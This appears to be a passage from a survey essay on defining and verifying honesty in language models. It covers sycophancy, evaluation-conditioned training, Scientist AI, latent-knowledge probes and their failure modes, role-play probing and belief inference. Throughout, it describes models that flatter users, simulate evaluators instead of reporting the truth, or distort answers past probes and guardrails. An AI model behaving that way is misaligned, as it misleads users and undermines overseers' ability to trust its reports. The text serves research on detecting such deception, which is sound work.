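The students also kept some of the errors. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to last because they are often simple to learn. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. If raters reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a short rule that earns a lot of reward, so a bias towards simplicity would favour it.

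Developers could also base feedback on the network's internals instead of its answers, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. Their theorem doesn't cover this kind of feedback. There is some evidence that the internals contain relevant information. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for patterns in their activations that tracked the truth even when the answers were wrong. A reward based on a probe, a small classifier that reads such patterns, could distinguish two agents that behave identically. But if the probe were right throughout training and wrong somewhere else, an agent that merely satisfied the probe could receive as much reward as an honest one, and the developers would need a reason to rule it out.

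### Telling the network who is judging it

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, which adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. The network learns to give the answers that the described evaluator would reward. After training, the developers put in the prompt a description of a better evaluator than any used in training.

The method is, in effect, to train an evaluation simulator on purpose and then change the evaluator. This makes sense in terms of the impossibility theorem, because if the evaluator is never wrong, its most probable verdict is always the most probable truth, and a network that simulates it gives honest answers.

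In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available language model, on 3,150 political prompts paired with answers slanted towards one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version was trained with the correct label for each slant, another with shuffled labels, and a third with none. The researchers then tested the versions trained with labels under a new label, "UNBIASED", and used another language model to judge whether they treated opposite sides of an issue alike.

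| Model | Even-handed on |
|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% of pairs |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels undid just under half of the damage from the slanted data. Harris and colleagues call the results directional, partly because the judge was from the same model family as the model that wrote the training answers.

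The other experiment is closer to the code reviewer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's proposed answer and had to classify the answer as right or wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*.

| Model's verdict | User's answer is wrong | User's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | *s* | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger |
| "Incorrect" | 1 | 0 |

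In training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage of the maximum, from 33% to 100%. In testing, the prompt gave 0%, which never appeared in training. The researchers ran each version nine times with different random seeds.

| Model | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
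| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

About half of the users' answers were wrong. The networks trained without labels approved nearly all of these wrong answers, while those trained with correct labels approved a little over 40% on average. Six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to follow the label, and the other three stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

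The rewards explain why training without labels changed so little. The average value of *s* is 1, so when a network without a label detects a wrong answer, its expected reward is 1 whether it flatters the user or corrects him. Training therefore favoured neither response, and the network kept its initial behaviour.

The rewards also make the test easier than the problem that the impossibility theorem describes. When the label was below 67%, *s* was below 1 and correcting the user earned a higher reward than flattering him. A network that had learned this only had to extend the pattern to 0%. In the code-correctness example, no evaluator in training can judge the subtle programs, so the network has no such pattern to extend.

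Harris and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the labels will describe the evaluators imperfectly. They reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving feedback that reflects exactly what one wants, and that the method only has to improve on current training to be useful. The second is that a network may treat a label as a clue to which real raters will score it, and so discount a description of an ideal rater who doesn't exist. They expect networks to take such labels seriously to some extent, because a network gains from any information about its evaluator, but they are uncertain. This objection raises a new ambiguity, because following the description and predicting the actual raters earn the same reward in training and differ only when the description fits no real rater.

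### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a different kind of system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world. Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to such systems too, since a non-agentic predictor still learns to answer questions from feedback that may be wrong in other situations.

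In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal safety case for the predictor. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both this paper and the impossibility paper. The proposal first changes the training data. Its pipeline would record most text as an event in which someone made a claim, for example that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Only measurements, executed computations and proven statements would count as facts. The predictor would treat whether the Earth is accelerating upward as a latent variable and assign it a probability. A user could then ask whether a claim is true instead of what people say about it.

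The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The developers start with a prior that spreads probability over causal models of the world and favours models with short descriptions, and they update it on the data:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ the dataset. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates $P_n$, with outputs that do not depend on what will happen when people read them. The posterior therefore takes the place of the agent's own beliefs in the definition used by Friedl and colleagues. Nobody can compute it exactly for a dataset of this kind, so nobody could check a particular predictor's answers against it directly.

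In principle, the target removes the indifference because it specifies one probability for every question, including questions about things nobody can observe, so two predictors that differ on such a question can't both match it. But this helps only if "the program is correct" has the same meaning in the posterior as it does for people. A causal model in which the sentence is true whenever well-informed people would accept it might explain the same recorded claims, and the choice between that model and one with the intended meaning would then depend on the prior.

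Bengio and colleagues assume that their framework will favour real facts because these explain claims from many sources at once, and that the meaning of factual sentences will carry over to areas with few direct observations. They describe these assumptions as premises that need empirical support, not as consequences of the framework. The proposal therefore also relies on an inductive bias, but has the advantage of stating it in a prior that people can examine.

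They also offer something that the impossibility theorem lacks, a bound on how likely a bad outcome is. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the harm the answer could cause and withhold it if the estimate were too high. A predictor is dangerous if, behind this guardrail, it would still make some specified harm too likely. They prove that at any step of training

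$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

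Nobody has measured $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

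The human simulator is a difficult case for this argument. It would underestimate danger whenever a person would be fooled, and because these errors would all follow from one rule, they would not require many separate coincidences. A predictor that learned what people say might drift towards this rule without any reward for causing harm. The rewritten data is supposed to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues only give requirements for the rewriting and no finished algorithm. They also do not claim to solve the full problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

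Their partial answer is to make the predictor reason in sentences. An Explainer component proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor assigns each one a probability and combines them into its answer. If a rationale sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal, Bengio accepts that such a predictor may withhold what it knows but argues that it won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident.

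The 2026 paper is more guarded and concedes that "ELK is not fully resolved". The network could hold beliefs in internal representations that no sentence expresses, and an optimiser hidden in its weights could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would have to be detectable from the explanations or keep up the coordinated errors that their bound makes improbable. If it did neither in the cases people checked, those people would have to look for the network's beliefs in its activations.

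## Reading belief from a network's activations

When a language model reads a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at each layer, mixing in information from earlier words. A probe converts the activations at one layer into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers interpret as the probability the network gives to the sentence being true.

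The simplest probes multiply each activation by a fixed weight, add up the results and a constant, and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's weights were 1 and −2. The total is 1, which the usual squeezing function, σ, turns into 0.73. In general, the reading is

$$g(x,p) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,p) + b\big)$$

where φ(*x*,*p*) is the list of activations after the network has read the input *x* followed by a sentence stating *p*, θ is the list of weights and *b* is the constant.

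Under one proposal for the missing belief function, a network believes *p* when the probe's reading for *p* is above one half, and it is honest if its statements agree with the probe. An investigator can compute this reading for any sentence, whereas a causal diagram has to be written down before she can use it. She still has to choose the probe's parameters θ and *b* and justify calling the result belief.

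### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed choosing the probe's weights without using labels for which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature of the activations that obeys the same logic as truth. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true, so the probabilities the probe assigns to them should add up to 1.

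The two statements also differ in their last word, and a probe could satisfy the logic by detecting that word. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract from each activation its average over all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, as the case may be. They then choose the weights that minimise the average, over all the questions, of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \big[\min(p^+, p^-)\big]^2$$

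where $p^+$ is the probe's reading for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ its reading for the "No" statement. The first term penalises readings that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision.

| Reading for "Yes" | Reading for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

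A probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every statement if the loss had no confidence term, or 0 for every statement if it had no consistency term. The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. This is 0.85 in the first row, so the answer is "yes", and 0.15 in the last row, so the answer is "no", although the loss is the same. Minimizing the loss can separate the statements into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggest that logical conjunctions could settle this in principle, but in their evaluation they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

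Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one reply, and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Another experiment is more relevant to honesty. The prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to continue in the same way. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So in at least one network, a probe could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activations after the outputs had become less reliable.

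### Other features with the same logic

The method assumes that few features other than truth behave this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions does. Suppose the property is having an even number of letters. If $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0 for every question with that property, and the reverse for every other question, then each pair of readings adds up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

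Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a less decisive probe's answers can change without changing its loss. Replacing both readings with 1 minus their value reverses the probe's answer to a question, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The original formula is slightly biased towards low readings and gives these pairs losses of 0.05 and 0.02, so they use a corrected version that gives both pairs the same loss.

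These theorems show that a suitable function exists. They don't show that a linear probe could compute it from a real network's activations, or that training would find it. The paper that proves them therefore also reports experiments. In one, on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each prompt contained a film review and a statement that the review was positive or negative, followed by either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Without the added words, the probes mostly classified the reviews correctly. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number identified the added word every time.

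In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A third prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes gave the wrong answer expected of Alice, but they were accurate on other topics.

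Farquhar and colleagues note that their Alice probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. In the film review experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the statement. Whether the probe tracked Alice's beliefs or only matched words, it would not be reading the network's own belief about the review.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) adds more logical requirements by extending the loss to several related events and several probes at once. It suggests that if even the best probes have a high loss, the network may have no beliefs about those events. The added requirements would exclude the random words, but not the opinions of a sensible character, which are as consistent as the network's own. Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them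 and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a network that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different groups and famous people believe.

It is also unclear how much the consistency requirement contributed. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search gave similar answers to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. Both methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes but not always truth.

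### Probes trained on known facts

The alternative is to train the probe on labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested they had found something more general than facts about one subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and tested the probes on negated sentences. Probes on the last layer correctly classified 82.6% of scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 40.8% of negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by "doesn't" would get roughly 17% of the negations right, so the probes responded to negation, but not as they would if they were detecting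 truth. Adding the unnegated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

Developers can fix this fault with more negations in the training data. The conceptual objection is harder to answer, because people can label only well-settled claims, and many properties coincide with truth on such claims. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being both true and easily verified online, and being believed by most Westerners. These properties no longer coincide with truth on the questions for which a supervisor needs a probe, such as whether a program contains a bug that no engineer can find. The human simulator in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge also matches every correct label that people can provide.

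Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a network knows. Labels record what people know, so if a probe disagrees with a label, the probe may have misread the network, or the probe may have correctly detected the network's false belief.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy and logical consistency are each too weak alone but useful when combined with two further criteria.

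| Criterion | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about settled facts that the network should know | A consistent feature unrelated to truth, such as the one that separates "Banana" from "Shed" |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them | A feature that marks "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as both true |
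| Uniformity | The same way of decoding the activations works across subjects | A feature that tracks truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The network relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | Information that a probe can recover but the network ignores |

The first three can be written as inequalities once someone chooses the test sentences and a tolerance ε. Let *g*(*s*) be the probe's reading for sentence *s*, and let $y_i$ be 1 if sentence $s_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy and the simplest part of coherence become

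$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(s_i) - y_i\big)^2 \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|g(s) + g(\neg s) - 1\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The left side of the first inequality is the average Brier loss. Coherence also needs conditions for paraphrases and for other logical combinations. For example, a conjunction must never get a higher probability than either of its parts. Uniformity requires the same θ and *b* to satisfy the accuracy condition for each subject separately.

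Herrmann and Levinstein treat all of these as matters of degree and set no threshold for any of them. They regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement. If a network tracked truth in a different way for each subject, they would grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on known facts would not show what it believes about new ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes that carried over between sets of simple statements, but they also found, as Herrmann and Levinstein report, that truth sometimes lay along different directions in the activations for closely related statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

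Use is the hardest criterion to formalize. An investigator can push the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side of the probe and see whether the network gives worse advice about rain. The size of the change in output is easy to measure, but a mathematical condition that it be large would not be enough. The criterion requires the state to play the role of a belief, and the change a belief should cause depends on the network's goal. A network with the goal of informing people and one with the goal of misleading them would both benefit from knowing what umbrellas do, but would use that knowledge differently.

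An internal representation of the network's upcoming answer could also pass all four tests if the network usually answers correctly. It would be accurate and as coherent as the answers, and altering it would change the output. Using it as the belief function would make the network honest by definition. To rule it out, an investigator needs cases in which the network gives a false answer but could be expected to have learned that the answer is false.

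### Finding a state and showing that the network uses it

Some experiments avoid the problem of labels by giving the network a task in which probability theory fixes the right credence. Suppose a server is either healthy or faulty, and passes a test 90% of the time when healthy and 40% when faulty. An observer who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the server is healthy should raise it to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69, after seeing one pass. If the server sometimes switches between the two conditions, the observer has to keep revising this number as results come in. Such a process is called a hidden Markov model, and the observer's current probabilities are called her belief state.

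*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover these belief states from the activations of ordinary language models. The researchers gave the models long sequences from such processes, trained each probe on 1,000 positions after the first 15,000, and tested it on 4,000 others. They also checked a simpler explanation, that the model tracks only the probabilities of the next symbol. Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones, so a network could predict the next symbol well without representing the full state.

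The same kind of task shows the need to test separately whether a model uses the information a probe reads. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that probes could accurately read the belief state in a model's first three layers. The researchers then replaced activations in these layers with activations from a different sequence, a technique called patching. The model's predictions did not change to match the other sequence, even when the researchers replaced everything the layer passed on. An investigator who treated those early readings as belief would be relying on information that the model had not been shown to use.

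Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They find the single-head results particularly encouraging, and conclude that the results overall support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play.

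None of the criteria failed outright, but the one that was only moderately met matters a great deal for a definition of honesty. If a probe's reading changes when someone rewords the claim, the same report can count as honest under one wording and dishonest under another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds little exact coherence in models' representations, so it measures degrees of coherence and treats the departures as something to study. That is sensible for describing a network, but a proof of honesty would need to specify how much incoherence it tolerates and what to conclude when the probe's readings differ between two wordings.

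*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reads the evidence from probes more favourably. It describes a classifier that separated unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy using the activations of layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and concludes that a model may have determined the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. But Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that many such results come from unrealistic artificial datasets, which limits what they show about text that a model generates itself, the kind of text that honesty concerns.

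Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reject matching internal features to beliefs and desires as too fragile, and want interpretability to start from behaviour. The criterion of use already includes behaviour in its test, but only after a probe has found a candidate.

### Models playing historical characters

A model playing a role may say things that it could be expected to know are false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained and prompted models to speak as people such as Darwin, and tested whether the models' internal representations of truth changed along with their words. For each of 15 characters, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these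 with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

They mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. They also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, the model had asserted a false claim and a user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the model had to answer a question whose answer depended on the claim.

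After ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers given in character, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but its false claims scored only 0.05 higher on the probe than before fine-tuning.

A second method, Open Character Training, builds in the character more thoroughly, using a written description of its voice and worldview. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

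| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of false claims | Defended them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The claims in the last row were not a character's beliefs. The rise in the probe score is for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, while the behavioural tests also covered other subjects.)

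The first row is good evidence that a probe can read something other than the words a model is about to say. The fine-tuned model asserted the claims fluently but usually withdrew them when challenged, often while staying in character. The probe also seems to have avoided the problem Farquhar and colleagues found, in which an unsupervised probe learned a character's opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish what the characters believed from what they rejected, and its direction in the activations was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

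The second row shows a problem with choosing one probe in advance. Training can rotate the direction that best separates true from false statements, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. After Open Character Training, the new probe gave lower scores than before to modern truths that the character's era rejected, but the original probe did not show this change. A model playing Darwin that denied a modern fact might therefore look somewhat more sincere under the new probe than under the old one. Consistent with the new probe's scores, this model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, but one would expect that from a committed actor as well as from a believer.

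The layer at which the investigator reads the network also matters. The original probe was trained on plain text. On statements in chat format, it ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Sturgeon and colleagues nevertheless report a result of 0.12 for Open Character Training at layer 30. The result at layer 56 is 0.20.

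Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. Their own figures make this a serious possibility. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the characters' false beliefs, such as claims about the aether, scored 0.43 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before the model had played any character. A model that knows physics should not find these claims that credible, but many educated people once asserted them and many books repeat them. Sturgeon and colleagues reduce this problem for their comparison by measuring changes instead of absolute scores, but that doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether one particular statement is sincere.

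Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with the model's behaviour on individual statements. The fine-tuned model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. It defended higher-scoring statements more often for 14 of the 15 characters, but the correlation was only 0.21. They conclude that probes and behaviour can each mislead when used alone and are more informative together.

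### What agreement with a probe proves

Suppose an investigator chooses a probe *g* and a finite list *R* of inputs, and agrees with the developers on how to tell what an output claims. She can then state honesty as

$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } p \text{ that } f(x) \text{ affirms or denies:} \quad \mathbf{1}\big[g(x,p) > \tfrac12\big] = A(x, f(x), p)$$

where the left side is 1 if the reading is above one half and 0 otherwise. Every term is now computable. For 10,000 program reviews that each make one claim, she has to run the network once to get each review and once more to read the activations for its claim. If all 10,000 agree, she has proved the statement for this network, and one disagreement refutes it. No other formal statement of honesty discussed so far is this easy to check for a trained network. The result says nothing about inputs outside *R*, so she can't extend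 it to a distributional shift without adding the shifted inputs to the list.

She has proved agreement with *g*. Whether this is also honesty depends on whether *g* reads belief, which the calculation does not test. If the probe reads plausibility, a network that has correctly inferred that an odd-looking program is sound will count as dishonest when it says so, and a plausible lie will count as honest. If the probe reads what a well-informed person would conclude, its output will match an evaluation simulator's on exactly the programs whose bugs no engineer can detect.

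Even a good probe can flag more honest reports than lies when lies are rare. Suppose a probe misreads belief 6% of the time, whatever the network says, and 10 of every 1,000 reports are dishonest. The probe will flag about 9 of those 10 and about 59 of the 990 honest ones, so only about one flagged report in seven is a lie. A formal definition that required every report to match the probe's reading would therefore fail a completely honest network. Allowing some mismatches would fix this, but a dishonest network could use the same allowance to lie.

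To get a probe reading for "the program is correct", the investigator makes the network read that sentence after the input. The probe then measures the network's reaction to a claim it was given, while honesty concerns what the network believed as it wrote the report. The investigator can instead read the activations while the network writes the report, but the probe then has to work on a kind of text that its labelled statements didn't include, and it is more likely to pick up the answer the network is already going to give. An investigator who doubts the reading for either reason can ask the network related questions and check whether the answers fit it.

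## Inferring belief from a model's other answers

Suppose an investigator asks a network how likely a program is to be correct, whether it would release the program, and whether it would bet on the program working. If the network has a belief about the program, all three answers should depend on it, so she can infer the belief from the answers. This approach defines a network's belief as whatever best explains its answers to many different questions. The causal-game definition also inferred belief from decisions, but applying it required knowing what the agent would have done after observing the truth. Here the investigator only has to ask more questions and doesn't need the network's activations.

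### One hidden number for each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder put this approach into formulas. They study cases that turn on an uncertain yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For each case they assume a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the language model's credence that the fact holds. If $a_j$ is its answer to question *j*, with 1 for yes, then

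$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} \;=\; \alpha_j+\beta_j\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j>0$$

$\alpha_j$ sets how readily the language model says yes to question *j*, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the answer depends on its credence. Suppose $\alpha_j$ is log 4 and $\beta_j$ is 2 for a question about whether to release a program. The odds of a yes are then four times the square of the odds that the program is correct. A credence of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, so the odds of a yes are 9 and its probability is 0.9. At a credence of 0.2, the probability of a yes is also 0.2. The language model is equally likely to say yes or no at a credence of one third. For questions that ask for a probability, a separate formula makes the stated number vary at random around *z*.

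The formulas have to be this simple for the result to mean anything. If any relationship between *z* and the answers were allowed, one number could reproduce every possible pattern of answers by storing them in its decimal digits. Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive ensures that a higher credence never makes the language model less likely to choose the action that suits the fact.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a Werewolf game, as seen by a player who was not a werewolf, and judged whether another player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average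 response.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for the probability, as a number, a range or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve combined three wordings with four cut-offs. For the 20% cut-off, the first wording was an instruction to the language model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second stated that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point if not. Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three exactly when her credence is at least 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

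Suppose the language model accepts the bet that gains 4 points but declines one that gains 2, which is worth taking only at a credence of one third or higher. Its credence is then probably between 0.20 and 0.33. It should therefore screen the patient if told to screen at a probability of 10% or higher, decline if the threshold is 33%, and state a probability of about a quarter.

The researchers fitted the formulas on most of the cases and set aside 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three assessments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the assessments. They evaluated the predictions with the concordance index and R². The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction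 accounts for.

For highly capable language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. To test the formulas on new kinds of question, the researchers fitted them on two of the three wordings and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with domains. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

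The researchers also tried two hidden numbers per case, and more flexible curves linking the hidden number to the answers. Neither improved the predictions. The two-number test is relevant to honesty because a language model that believed one thing and reported another might need one number for each. But none of these prompts gave a language model a reason to misreport, so the result is little evidence of what would happen under pressure.

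Another check compares patients who have the same inferred number *z*. If the ones the language model chose to screen turn out to be sick more often than the others, its decisions used information about the disease that *z* doesn't contain. For highly capable language models, this leftover information was below 5% of its scale. This is one of the few checks that compare a model's decisions with the truth rather than with its other answers, but it works only where the investigator knows the truth.

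An investigator could adapt the method to test whether stated probabilities are honest. Let $r_i$ be the probability the language model states for case *i*, and let $\hat z_i$ be the credence she infers from its other fifteen answers. Over a list of cases *R*, the condition is

$$\text{for every } i\in R:\quad |r_i-\hat z_i|\le\varepsilon$$

She can check this for one particular network with 16 prompts per case. The result still relies on the stated probabilities, because the formulas set the scale of *z* by assuming that the stated number equals *z* on average. If a language model refuses the 2-point bet until its stated probability reaches one half, it may be cautious about bets or it may routinely overstate its credence, and its answers fit both explanations. Smolin and Wilder found that language models often do need a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction,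 although the effect largely disappears in the strongest model they examined.

### Whose belief is it?

A language model that reasons before answering can reach different conclusions on different attempts. The researchers measured this by having two language models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asking for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

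So the belief depends partly on the trained network and partly on the particular conversation. Answers from the same conversation usually predicted a decision better than answers from another one, sometimes much better. If a test measures a language model's beliefs in one conversation and its honesty in another, a mismatch could mean that the model lied or that it had reasoned its way to a different view.

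### Probabilities that don't add up

The hidden-number approach allows a lot of inconsistency. Each question has its own $\alpha$, so the formulas would still predict a language model well even if it always leaned slightly towards "yes" on questions of one form. The laws of probability are stricter. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that a program is correct and 0.6 that it is faulty. She should be willing to pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if the program is correct and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is faulty. If she buys both, she pays 1.30 and collects 1, whether or not the program is correct.

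Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for this kind of inconsistency in Jev, a TypeSafe system that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model. They used 160 short texts, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. For every text, they asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, whether one of the other two applied, and which label was right.

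The test needs no answer key because probability theory determines how the ten answers must relate to one another. For example, the probabilities of a label and its negation must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of the three labels.

| System | Average distance of a label and its negation from a total of 1 | Pairs in which it accepted both or rejected both, out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 |
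| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it writes out | 0.122 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" as its next word | 0.293 | 200 |

The two rows for Qwen3.8-27B describe the same network. When the researchers read its credence from the word it was about to output, it rejected both the label and the negation in 196 pairs. When they asked it to write out a probability, it mostly made the opposite error and accepted both. Li and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes partly from how one reads the probability and partly from the network's judgment.

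Jev was not fully consistent either. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and its errors were about five times as large as the random variation between repeated calls. The errors were concentrated on cases where it was unsure. The total for the pair differed from 1 by 0.142 on average when Jev's answer about a label was near one half, and by 0.018 when the answer was close to 0 or 1.

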